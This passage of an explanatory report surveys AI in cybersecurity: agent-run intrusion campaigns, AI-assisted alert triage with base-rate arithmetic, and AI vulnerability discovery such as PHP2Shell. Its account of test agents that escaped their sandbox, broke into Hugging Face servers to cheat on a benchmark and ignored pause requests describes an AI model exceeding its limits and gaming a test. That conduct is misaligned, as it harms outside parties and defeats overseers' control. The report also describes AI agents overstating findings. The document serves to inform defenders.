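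3. It acts: the model chooses a tool, and the framework runs it.
4. It reads the result, which the framework adds to the information for the next round.

The loop repeats until the model judges that it has reached the goal, a person stops it, or it runs out of time or money.

Ordinary attack software can also run many steps without a person, but it follows a fixed script and may stop when something unexpected happens. An agent can read an error message, work out a likely cause and try something else. On long jobs, the framework saves notes to files so the agent can resume days later.

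Attackers can also split a job among several agents. Typically, a lead agent, or orchestrator, breaks the goal into tasks and gives each to a subagent. One subagent might map a network while another sorts stolen files. The lead agent collects the results and decides what to do next. Because subagents can work at the same time, one attacker can pursue many targets at once.

### Why reliability matters

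An attack with several stages succeeds only if every necessary stage does. If the stages are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at the next, the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each stage:

overall success rate = rate for stage 1 × rate for stage 2 × … × rate for the last stage

For a hypothetical attack with eight stages, this gives:

| Success rate at each stage | Overall success rate |
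|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

A fairly small improvement at each stage can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Retrying can have the same effect. If an agent succeeds at a stage 90% of the time and can retry once, it fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. With one retry at every stage, the success rate of the whole attack rises from 43% to 92%.

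Real attempts are often not independent, though, because a second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. The firewall attacker's exploits failed on machines that the victim had patched, and trying again would not have changed that. If a 90% success rate means that a method always works on nine networks out of ten and never on the tenth, retrying does not raise the rate.

An agent also has to detect when a stage has failed. If it wrongly reports that a stolen password works, it will not retry, and any later stage that needs the password will fail too. Repeated attempts can set off alerts, which make the remaining stages harder.

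Sometimes the same networks are vulnerable at several stages, which helps the attacker. An organization that neglects its patches may well have weak passwords too, so a network that is easy to enter is often easy to explore. In the extreme case, all eight stages succeed on the same nine out of ten networks, and the overall success rate is 90% instead of the 43% expected if the stages were independent.

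The reliability an attacker needs depends on the target. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, an eight-stage attack works about once in 256 attempts, so an attacker who tries 10,000 networks would succeed against about 39. A spy who wants files from one specific ministry needs a much higher success rate.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

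People chose the targets and built the framework, in which Claude acted as both the orchestrator and the subagents. Claude explored the targets' systems, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It needed a person's approval to go from exploring a system to attacking it, to use stolen passwords to move through a network, and to make the final decision on which data to take.

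Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. The company based this estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at times came in at several per second.

Two examples in the same report give a rough check. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the person did about 1% to 14% of the work in both examples.

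Measuring people's role by time understates its importance, because the attack could not go past an approval point without them. They also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

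### The cases reported in September 2026

By the following year, criminals were also using agents. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on 8 September 2026 that an attacker had stolen thousands of passwords, access keys and other login credentials in less than six hours. The theft happened in the second quarter of the year, and the attacker was probably after money.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organization's cloud computing account, then built a multi-agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents used the account to scan for vulnerabilities and collect other organizations' credentials, and fixed errors without an operator.

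Google did not estimate how much of the work humans did. A person evidently set up the framework and probably carried out the first break-in, but the agents needed little help after that. CyberInsider reports that the researchers found it notable how quickly and independently the agents combined hacking techniques, though they saw nothing new in the techniques themselves.

Two days later, Anthropic published its own collection of cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The amount of human work varied:

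- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It automated much of its work, from preparing phishing campaigns to stealing data. People mostly stepped in to adjust the instructions that drove this automation.
- A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organizations. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents, and some of the research continued while the operators were away. People mainly developed the system, read its results and took part in intrusions once they had a way in.
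- A criminal affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best example is probably a hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, this person worked alone and targeted European political parties.

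Other cases fit the conclusion less well. Anthropic links the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage operation. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company.

The conclusion also seems to conflict with the Talos finding that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. A change in which skills matter may partly explain this. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned by March 2026, Anthropic found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Many beginners may lack the skill to set up and direct a group of agents well.

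### An attack with no person in the loop

In September, Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report of one. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the system, which Google calls exploit_agent. It combines several AI agents to identify the vulnerability that a new patch fixes, write an exploit, and use it on computers that don't yet have the patch, without needing a person to approve the attack.

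Google found the system on an exposed server, with data stolen from victims. The code comments were in Russian, and the data suggested the operator was targeting French media, entertainment and education websites.

This is the strongest evidence so far for attacks without human input, but "fully automated" needs qualifying because the account covers only the steps up to the break-in. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that attackers had automated finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Google also found scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and keeping access, but these are not necessarily AI agents. It is unclear whether AI ran the later stages of any intrusion.

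Exploit_agent may also do something easier than what Google ruled out in September. According to CyberInsider, Google's September statement applied to systems that find and exploit zero-days from start to finish. An attacker who starts from a patch already has a strong clue about where the vulnerability is.

It is also hard to say how well the system works, because Google did not disclose how many organizations the attackers had breached (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Some AI-generated exploits failed, and autonomous hacking tools often left traces that security teams could recognize.

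The human share of the work fell across these cases, although only Anthropic put a figure on it:

| Case | What people did | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Built the framework, chose targets, approved the main steps | 10% to 20% of total effort |
| Credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | Set up the agents and probably made the first break-in | No estimate; agents ran the scans and fixed errors |
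| ShinyHunters affiliate, disclosed September 2026 | Directed the operation | Very little; agents did "nearly all of the work" |
| Exploit_agent, disclosed November 2026 | Built and configured the system | None during the break-in, according to Google |

Attackers may not have to build their own framework. Google also saw intruders use two freely available ones, CAIRN and PentAGI, to target a US aerospace organization and organizations across Asia. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders guidance on intrusions that use such frameworks, which security professionals also use for authorized testing.

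### Models that entered real systems during tests

In several cases in 2026, AI models broke into real systems although nobody had told them to. This happened while the companies that made the models were testing them, not in criminal attacks.

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a vulnerability to obtain a hidden answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models ran in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access.

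On 8 July, agents exploited a vulnerability in an internal OpenAI service and reached the internet. They suspected that Hugging Face might have solutions to their tasks. Two days later, one agent found the publicly exposed credentials of 14 Hugging Face users. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

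The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. The break-in did not help their scores. Most of them already had the hidden answer but wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it.

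The agents also had no designated lead. OpenAI had intended many of them to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on the internal service. Some then looked for vulnerabilities, others searched for credentials, and others coordinated. They also interfered with one another, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

These messages are another reason to be careful with the reliability calculation, because once one agent found working credentials, others could use them without repeating the search. The agents' successes were therefore not independent, and counting them would exaggerate how often an agent could have broken in alone.

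OpenAI did not detect the July activity until 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. The agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, another cloud company.

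Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed cases from 2026 in which models under test entered real systems.

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that agents can carry out several stages of an intrusion against a real company over a number of days, without a person choosing the target or approving any step. It is much weaker evidence of what criminals can do now, because the main model was not public and ran with reduced safeguards, and the agents that drove the incident used an unusually large amount of computing power. Criminals would also want agents that stick to the assigned target, which these did not.

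These limits may not last. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts in its cases, but the maker of an open-source model cannot do that when attackers run the model on their own computers.

### Faster attacks with familiar methods

On 23 June 2026, two weeks before the agents reached the internet, an international alliance of intelligence agencies gave a similar warning. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported that the agencies expected AI models to be able to launch major cyberattacks and overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses within months.

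The Hugging Face incident supports part of this forecast because the agents got past the defenses of two technology companies. But it was smaller than the attacks the agencies described, and most known attackers still get in by simpler means. For example, the Russian group in Anthropic's report used stolen credentials to get into a North African government agency, where it took more than 300,000 national identity records.

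Research released around Black Hat, a large security conference held in August, reached a similar conclusion. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarizes several studies and finds that AI is making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the usual methods. Phishing, stolen credentials, badly configured systems and exposed services remain central risks. In one set of completed investigations, 75% involved problems with identity (who can log in) or privilege (what their account lets them do).

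The studies also reported breakout times of less than 30 minutes. Breakout time is the time between an attacker's first entry and their move to another system. Neither these times nor the 75% figure separates attacks that used AI from those that did not, so they cannot show how much of the speed comes from AI.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, reached the same conclusion in November, even as Google announced its first fully automated attack. He told Matthews that attackers mostly still go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". The agencies' warning and the August studies are compatible because an agent can overwhelm an organization with old methods if it uses them faster than the organization can fix its weaknesses.

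### GAO's claim about minimal human input

GAO is right about minimal human input if it means input while an attack is running. In the 2025 campaign, people spent minutes on tasks that Claude worked on for hours. If Google's account is correct, exploit_agent broke in without any human input, so "minimal" overstates the human role at that stage. GAO published its report only four days after Google's, so it probably could not consider this case.

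The phrase is less accurate for an attack as a whole. In the criminal and espionage cases, a person still had to build or configure the system and decide its purpose. Most of the attackers in Anthropic's cases also chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. GAO's wording does not distinguish an attack that needs a person's approval at several points from one that needs none.

"Emerging" is also a fair description. Hultquist told The Hacker News (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026) that Google now assumes all attackers use AI in some way, but using a chatbot to write an email is very different from running a group of agents. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, not typical, so they show that attacks with little human input happen but not how common they are.

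Removing the last few minutes of human work from an attack may matter more than their small share of the total work suggests. If each exploit needs ten minutes of a person's attention, one attacker can approve at most 48 in an eight-hour day, however many agents they run. Without that approval step, computing power and the number of vulnerable targets set the limit.

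## How defenders use AI to watch networks and sort alerts

Attackers can move from one computer to another in less than 30 minutes, so a security team has little time to notice them. They usually leave traces, but these are mixed in with a huge number of harmless events. Many large organizations have a security operations center (SOC), a team that monitors computers and networks for signs of attack. SOCs have long used machine learning to pick out suspicious events, and now also use generative AI to investigate the resulting alerts.

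### From event to decision

Suppose that at 3 a.m. someone logs in to a file server at the imaginary hospital with an accountant's password. The SOC handles the login in five steps:

1. The server records the login in a log. A security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from across the hospital and makes them searchable in one place.
2. Detection software scores the login. The accountant has never worked at night or used this server, so the score is high.
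3. The score passes a set threshold, and the SIEM adds an alert to the analysts' queue.
4. An analyst gathers context, such as where the login came from, whose laptop it was and what the account did next.
5. The analyst either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a more senior colleague. The accountant may be finishing the annual accounts at home, or an attacker may have her password.

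Sorting alerts this way is called triage. Older machine learning does most of the scoring in step 2 because it processes events quickly and cheaply. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director and a contact for *AI and Cybersecurity*, thinks the amount of data makes security "perfect for AI". "The volume is unspeakable," he said, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Revolutionizes Cybersecurity by Doing What Humans Cannot*.

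Generative AI mostly helps with steps 4 and 5, partly because of its cost. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that even the simplest AI agent tested used about 5,000 tokens per alert. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes. At that rate, checking a million events a day would take 5 billion tokens, while checking 1,000 alerts would take 5 million.

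### Three ways to detect an attack

The oldest approach is to look for signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, such as the address of a server that criminals use. Matching is fast, and an analyst can see which pattern set off the alert. But a signature cannot catch an attack that nobody has cataloged, and attackers can alter their malware so it no longer matches. Axelsson (1999) pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a broader pattern would catch more variants but would also match more harmless activity.

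Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for a user, computer or network and flags activity that differs too much. One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record of activity and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary traffic makes larger errors when it reconstructs unusual traffic, so the size of the error can serve as a score for how unusual the traffic is.

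This method can catch new attacks and logins with stolen passwords, which may not match any signature. But most unusual behavior is harmless, and a new employee or a software update can look stranger than a patient attacker who copies the account owner's habits. The software may also learn to treat an attack as normal if the attacker was already in the network during training.

A classifier learns from events that people have labeled malicious or harmless. This works best when there are many examples that look similar everywhere, as with some kinds of phishing email, and less well for network activity. The Next Wave (2024), the National Security Agency's technology journal, prefers anomaly detectors for network activity. It argues that labeled data would not help much there, because threats keep changing and normal activity varies so much between networks. A classifier trained at a bank,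 for example, might flag a hospital's routine traffic.

Many security products combine these methods. According to Axelsson, researchers in the late 1980s already wanted to combine anomaly detection with rules about forbidden behavior, and to make the combined system reliable enough to respond to intrusions without human supervision.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false positives. Suppose the hospital's network generates 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

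true alerts = 20 × 99% ≈ 20

false alerts = 999,980 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 20 ÷ (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2%

If a detector is right about 99.9% of harmless events, but there are 50,000 of them for every malicious one, it will raise about 50 false alarms per malicious event. People often overlook how rare the thing they are looking for is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection, using the example of a small network with two intrusions a day that each affected ten records.

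With the same detector, the share of real alerts depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Catching more attacks makes much less difference. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 1.4% of alerts are real if the detector catches 70% of malicious events, compared with 1.9% if it catches 99%. Axelsson therefore considered false alarms the limiting factor. He doubted that detectors could reach a false-positive rate of 0.001% and still catch at least half of all intrusions, and he expected people to start ignoring alarms that were usually wrong.

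The calculation is a little too pessimistic because the hospital does not have to catch every malicious event. If an intrusion leaves ten traces and the detector has an independent 70% chance of catching each, it will almost never miss all ten. In practice the chances are rarely independent, as with an AI agent's retries. Still, several weak alerts about one account can together be good evidence, so linking alerts is useful.

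The hospital could raise the threshold for an alert, but it would miss more attacks. Or it could check each alert using information the detector did not have. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, 1,020 alerts take 170 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. SOCs hope to hand this work to generative AI.

### What generative AI does with an alert

A language model can turn hundreds of log entries into a short account of what happened and when. It can link alerts by searching for the same user, computer or internet address elsewhere. It can also draft a verdict, a report and a response, such as disabling the accountant's account until someone has spoken to her. Whether AI should be allowed to take that step without a person's approval is a separate policy question.

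Older automation can do some of this too, but an AI agent can adapt its searches to what it finds. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe the Companion, an agent they built for a university's SOC. It checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, finds the computer on the university's network that contacted that address, and works out whose computer it is. It then writes a report in the format the analysts already use.

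The Companion can read the university's systems but cannot change them, so a failed investigation only wastes time. It also runs on the SOC's own hardware, which keeps names and network details inside the organization.

According to Banstola and colleagues, Kramer and colleagues studied AI summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. They found that summaries AI wrote without human help often left out critical details or contained errors, and that summaries analysts and AI wrote together were better. Attackers can also put prompt injections in logs.

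### Studies of analysts' speed and accuracy

The largest reported gain comes from a vendor study. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. The 167 participants were professional analysts from outside the company. They were randomly assigned to work without the agent, to see its verdicts and explanations, or to receive emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. Each judged 25 emails.

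Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts who didn't. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as it made none on the 93 emails in the study, and that analysts never look at emails it has cleared, which is how the product normally works. When Bono assumed a less accurate agent and a larger share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the agent sorting the queue and removing emails from it, rather than from its explanations.

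The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025) reports smaller gains from another study involving a vendor. The alliance, an industry association, worked with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst. People using the AI finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. According to IT Brief New Zealand, researchers randomly assigned 148 people to work on simulated cases with or without AI and scored them against experts' ideal answers. The alliance says Dropzone, one of its corporate members, did not influence the findings.

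Both studies used random assignment, so they are good evidence that these products can speed up the tasks tested. But the Dropzone study covered only escalated alerts in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding, as Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) notes. The study therefore could not show how often AI would dismiss a real attack earlier in the process.

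Banstola and colleagues studied real work instead. Two of the researchers spent 14 months as analysts in the university's SOC, and other analysts could use the Companion during the last four. The researchers examined 108 tickets, the SOC's records of individual alerts, from six experienced analysts:

- In 91% of tickets, the analyst reused at least some of the Companion's text.
- In 67%, the analyst kept its verdict.
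- In 69%, the analyst kept its recommendation.

The analysts trusted the AI's research more than its conclusions, often because they had context it lacked. The AI labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved a type of internet connection that looks suspicious in isolation but is normal at a university where students run their own devices.

Analysts also seemed more willing to use the Companion when they could check its evidence quickly. In its first four weeks, they used it for only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating its searches by hand. Use rose after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, and in the last four weeks the Companion handled 48% of the SOC's tickets. The researchers did not run a controlled comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

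The time savings are uncertain. Banstola and colleagues estimate them at 30% to 50% for the three main users, but nobody had timed the same analysts without AI. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with their estimate of about 15 minutes for ordinary manual work. Another took 20.6 minutes, which was longer than their estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket but within the range they gave for complex ones. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked those it could handle well.

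Federal evidence is thinner. In May 2026, Tammy Barbour of CISA told a conference that AI automation lets the agency's analysts "do triage very fast", according to CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026). CISA officials said the agency's security operations unit had benefited most from the automation, but gave no figures. Barbour also said the agency was still in its "infancy" in adopting the technology.

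A 2024 GAO audit shows why such statements need checking. It found that one of the two cybersecurity uses of AI listed by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was not AI. The other detects personal information rather than attacks, and the department had not documented the source of the data used to develop it.

### How often AI clears a real attack

A false positive wastes an analyst's time, but a missed attack can be far worse because a closed alert may never get another look. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC workers at 17 organizations who had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports but rejected them for core decisions such as analyzing incidents. As they handed more work to AI, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks missed through overreliance.

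Bono's experiment supports that worry. He changed some of the agent's verdicts and explanations to make them wrong, then compared analysts who saw them with analysts working without AI:

| What the analyst did | Without AI | With AI verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a malicious email that the agent had flagged correctly | 82% | 88% |
| Accepted a harmless email as malicious after the agent had wrongly flagged it | 48% | 54% |
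| Missed a malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared | 17% | 46% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. Analysts did not simply accept the agent's warnings, but they often accepted its "not malicious" verdicts. This was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that 95% of those verdicts were correct.

Bono concludes that people have little reason to review emails the agent has cleared. Skipping that review saves time, but human review then gives weak protection against the agent's most dangerous mistakes.

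The university study shows a similar pattern. Judging by the published counts, the Companion called 38 alerts harmless and the analysts agreed every time. It may have been right each time, but nobody investigated the alerts independently. Banstola and colleagues are reassured by the errors that analysts caught, including an internet address the Companion had made up, but those errors cannot show how many the analysts missed.

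Researchers can measure how many attack alerts an AI misses by testing it on data where they already know which alerts came from an attack. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack and had AI agents investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Five common agent designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

Agents often mistook an empty search result for a sign of safety. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Having an agent review its own work made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

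The researchers then built a system that missed only 3.1%. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides whether to accept it or ask for more evidence. The system can close an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough.

This system also wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless alerts. If both error rates held at the imaginary hospital, its 1,020 daily alerts would shrink to about 31, of which 19 would be real. That would solve much of the base-rate problem, but the system would miss a malicious event roughly every other day.

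It is too early to expect this in practice. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it. The attack alerts were also unusually uniform: 220 of the 225 came from two rules about website errors. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts in the sample with no false alarms, which is better than the new system did. This shortcut would fail on most real networks, where website errors are often harmless.

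The high miss rates of the common designs may be out of date too, because the main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified every real alert in a small test and dismissed 46 of 50 false ones. But Tsegai and colleagues explain that this test was easier in one respect, because it gave the AI a selected recording of network traffic to examine, while their own agents had to decide what to look for.

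The results on false alerts also look less impressive at a realistic base rate. With 4 out of every 50 false alerts wrongly kept, 80 of the hospital's 1,000 would remain, along with the 20 real alerts.

None of these studies measured how many attacks AI misses in a live network, where nobody has a complete list of attacks to compare with its verdicts. Experts could recheck a sample of cleared alerts, but this is inefficient because so few of them are real attacks. In the hospital example, about one in 1,600 cleared alerts would be real, so a check of 100 would find no real attacks 94% of the time. Staging practice attacks and counting how many the AI clears would take much less work, but it would cover only the kinds of attack the testers thought to try.

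## How AI finds software flaws and how quickly they are fixed

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, whereas triage starts only after an attacker has left traces. This could prevent many intrusions, since exploits were the most common entry point in Mandiant's 2025 data. But attackers can search the same code with similar models, so the benefit also depends on how quickly owners install the patches.

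### How an AI system searches code

Suppose the imaginary hospital has a program that lets patients upload documents. The program sets aside memory for a file name of 100 characters but never checks how long the name is. An AI system could find and fix this vulnerability in five steps:

1. It reads the code, following the file name from the upload page to the place where the program stores it.
2. It suspects a flaw, because nothing along the way limits the length.
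3. It tests the suspicion by uploading a file with a much longer name to an isolated copy of the program.
4. It confirms the flaw. The copy crashes because the name has overwritten other data, and the system checks that an outsider could really send such a file.
5. It proposes a patch that rejects long names, then repeats the upload and runs the program's usual tests to check that nothing else has broken.

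The third and fourth steps matter most, because a language model can write a convincing description of a vulnerability that does not exist. A reproducible crash is much better evidence of a flaw, but it does not show how serious the flaw is, since many crashes only stop a program and give an attacker no control over it.

Programmers have long had two other automated ways to look for flaws. One is a rule-based scanner, which compares the code with a list of dangerous patterns without running it. In the hospital's software, it might flag every place where text is copied without checking the length, including places where an earlier check makes the copy safe. Scanners are quick and cover the whole program, but people have to sort through the false positives.

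The other method, fuzzing, runs the program with huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. The crashes are real, but a fuzzer may never produce the input needed to reach a flaw deep in the program. It also tends to miss flaws that leave the program running normally.

Language models are better at finding this last kind, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. A model can work out what a programmer meant the code to do and find where the code does something else. Models still have trouble with complicated permission rules in large companies' software. AI systems also often use the older tools, for instance by running a fuzzer on code that looks suspicious.

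### Results from contests and companies

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested fully automated systems in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems searched real open-source software in which the organizers had planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organizers had not planted. Planted flaws make a fair test because the organizers know the answers, but they may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of review.

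In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could fix vulnerabilities before similar models became widely available. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. More than 99% had no patch yet, partly because the search had just begun and partly because a model can find flaws much faster than people can fix them.

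Google has published a smaller but stricter count for CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches. By October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes. Someone responsible for the software judged each of these fixes useful, whereas a company's total of "findings" may include duplicates and mistakes.

### The first zero-day exploit linked to AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. Criminals were planning to use it against many organizations at once.

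Scanners and fuzzers tend to miss this kind of vulnerability. The tool's developer had written code with an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the rule requiring a second proof. The program did not crash or show any other sign of an error.

Google has "high confidence" that AI helped to find the vulnerability and write the exploit, though it does not think the attackers used Gemini. The exploit contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the AI seems to have made up. This is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that AI found the vulnerability, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google told the tool's maker about the vulnerability and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

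Attackers also use AI on publicly known vulnerabilities. Google saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze such vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. That way, the group could build a collection of exploits that would be impractical to manage by hand.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best-documented case of AI-assisted discovery involves PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, together known as PHP2Shell. Both could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

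PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, when one of them noticed it while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). If a request used up its allowed memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team suspected that an attacker could use this but found no way to do it.

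The team considered several fixes. Some would have broken existing software or made servers easier to crash, and others would have required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP. A Calif researcher using the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported a working attack 12 days later, on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further ways to exploit it on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own.

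The headline of Constantin's article, that AI found the two bugs "first", is misleading for the memory problem, where AI helped turn an old suspicion into a working attack. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the models helped researchers work through failed tests and choose the next experiment.

Calif thinks its researcher's knowledge of PHP's past bugs mattered more than the model. The official credits give this some support, since they name only Calif, Wiz and OpenAI, even though PHP's developers had scanned the code with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. But those developers knew PHP's history at least as well as the researcher did and had not found an attack in two years. They were busy with other work, and the model may have helped most by making a long search practical.

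The proof led everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation to make fixing the flaw their main task, and they finished in 71 days. The people involved kept the details secret during that time. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, prepared protections in advance.

### The leak

The developers planned to release the patches on 22 October. Popular AI's account, based partly on the PHP Foundation's, gives the sequence of mistakes that upset the plan:

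- On 20 October, the vulnerabilities' catalog numbers began circulating online. They revealed no technical details, but the developers moved the release forward by a day.
- Calif accidentally published a video demonstrating an attack, and copies spread after the company removed it.
- On the morning of 21 October, the software supplier Chainguard released packages containing the fixes more than six hours early. Anyone could compare them with the old versions to see what had changed.

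Daniel Scherzer, a PHP developer, published the fixes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

Many organizations took systems offline rather than wait for the patch. The EU's cybersecurity service and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised them to do so, Constantin reports. According to Popular AI, operators around the world, including government agencies and media organizations, took websites offline on 21 October. The outages were precautions and do not mean that attackers had broken into those sites.

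### What attackers did with the PHP flaws

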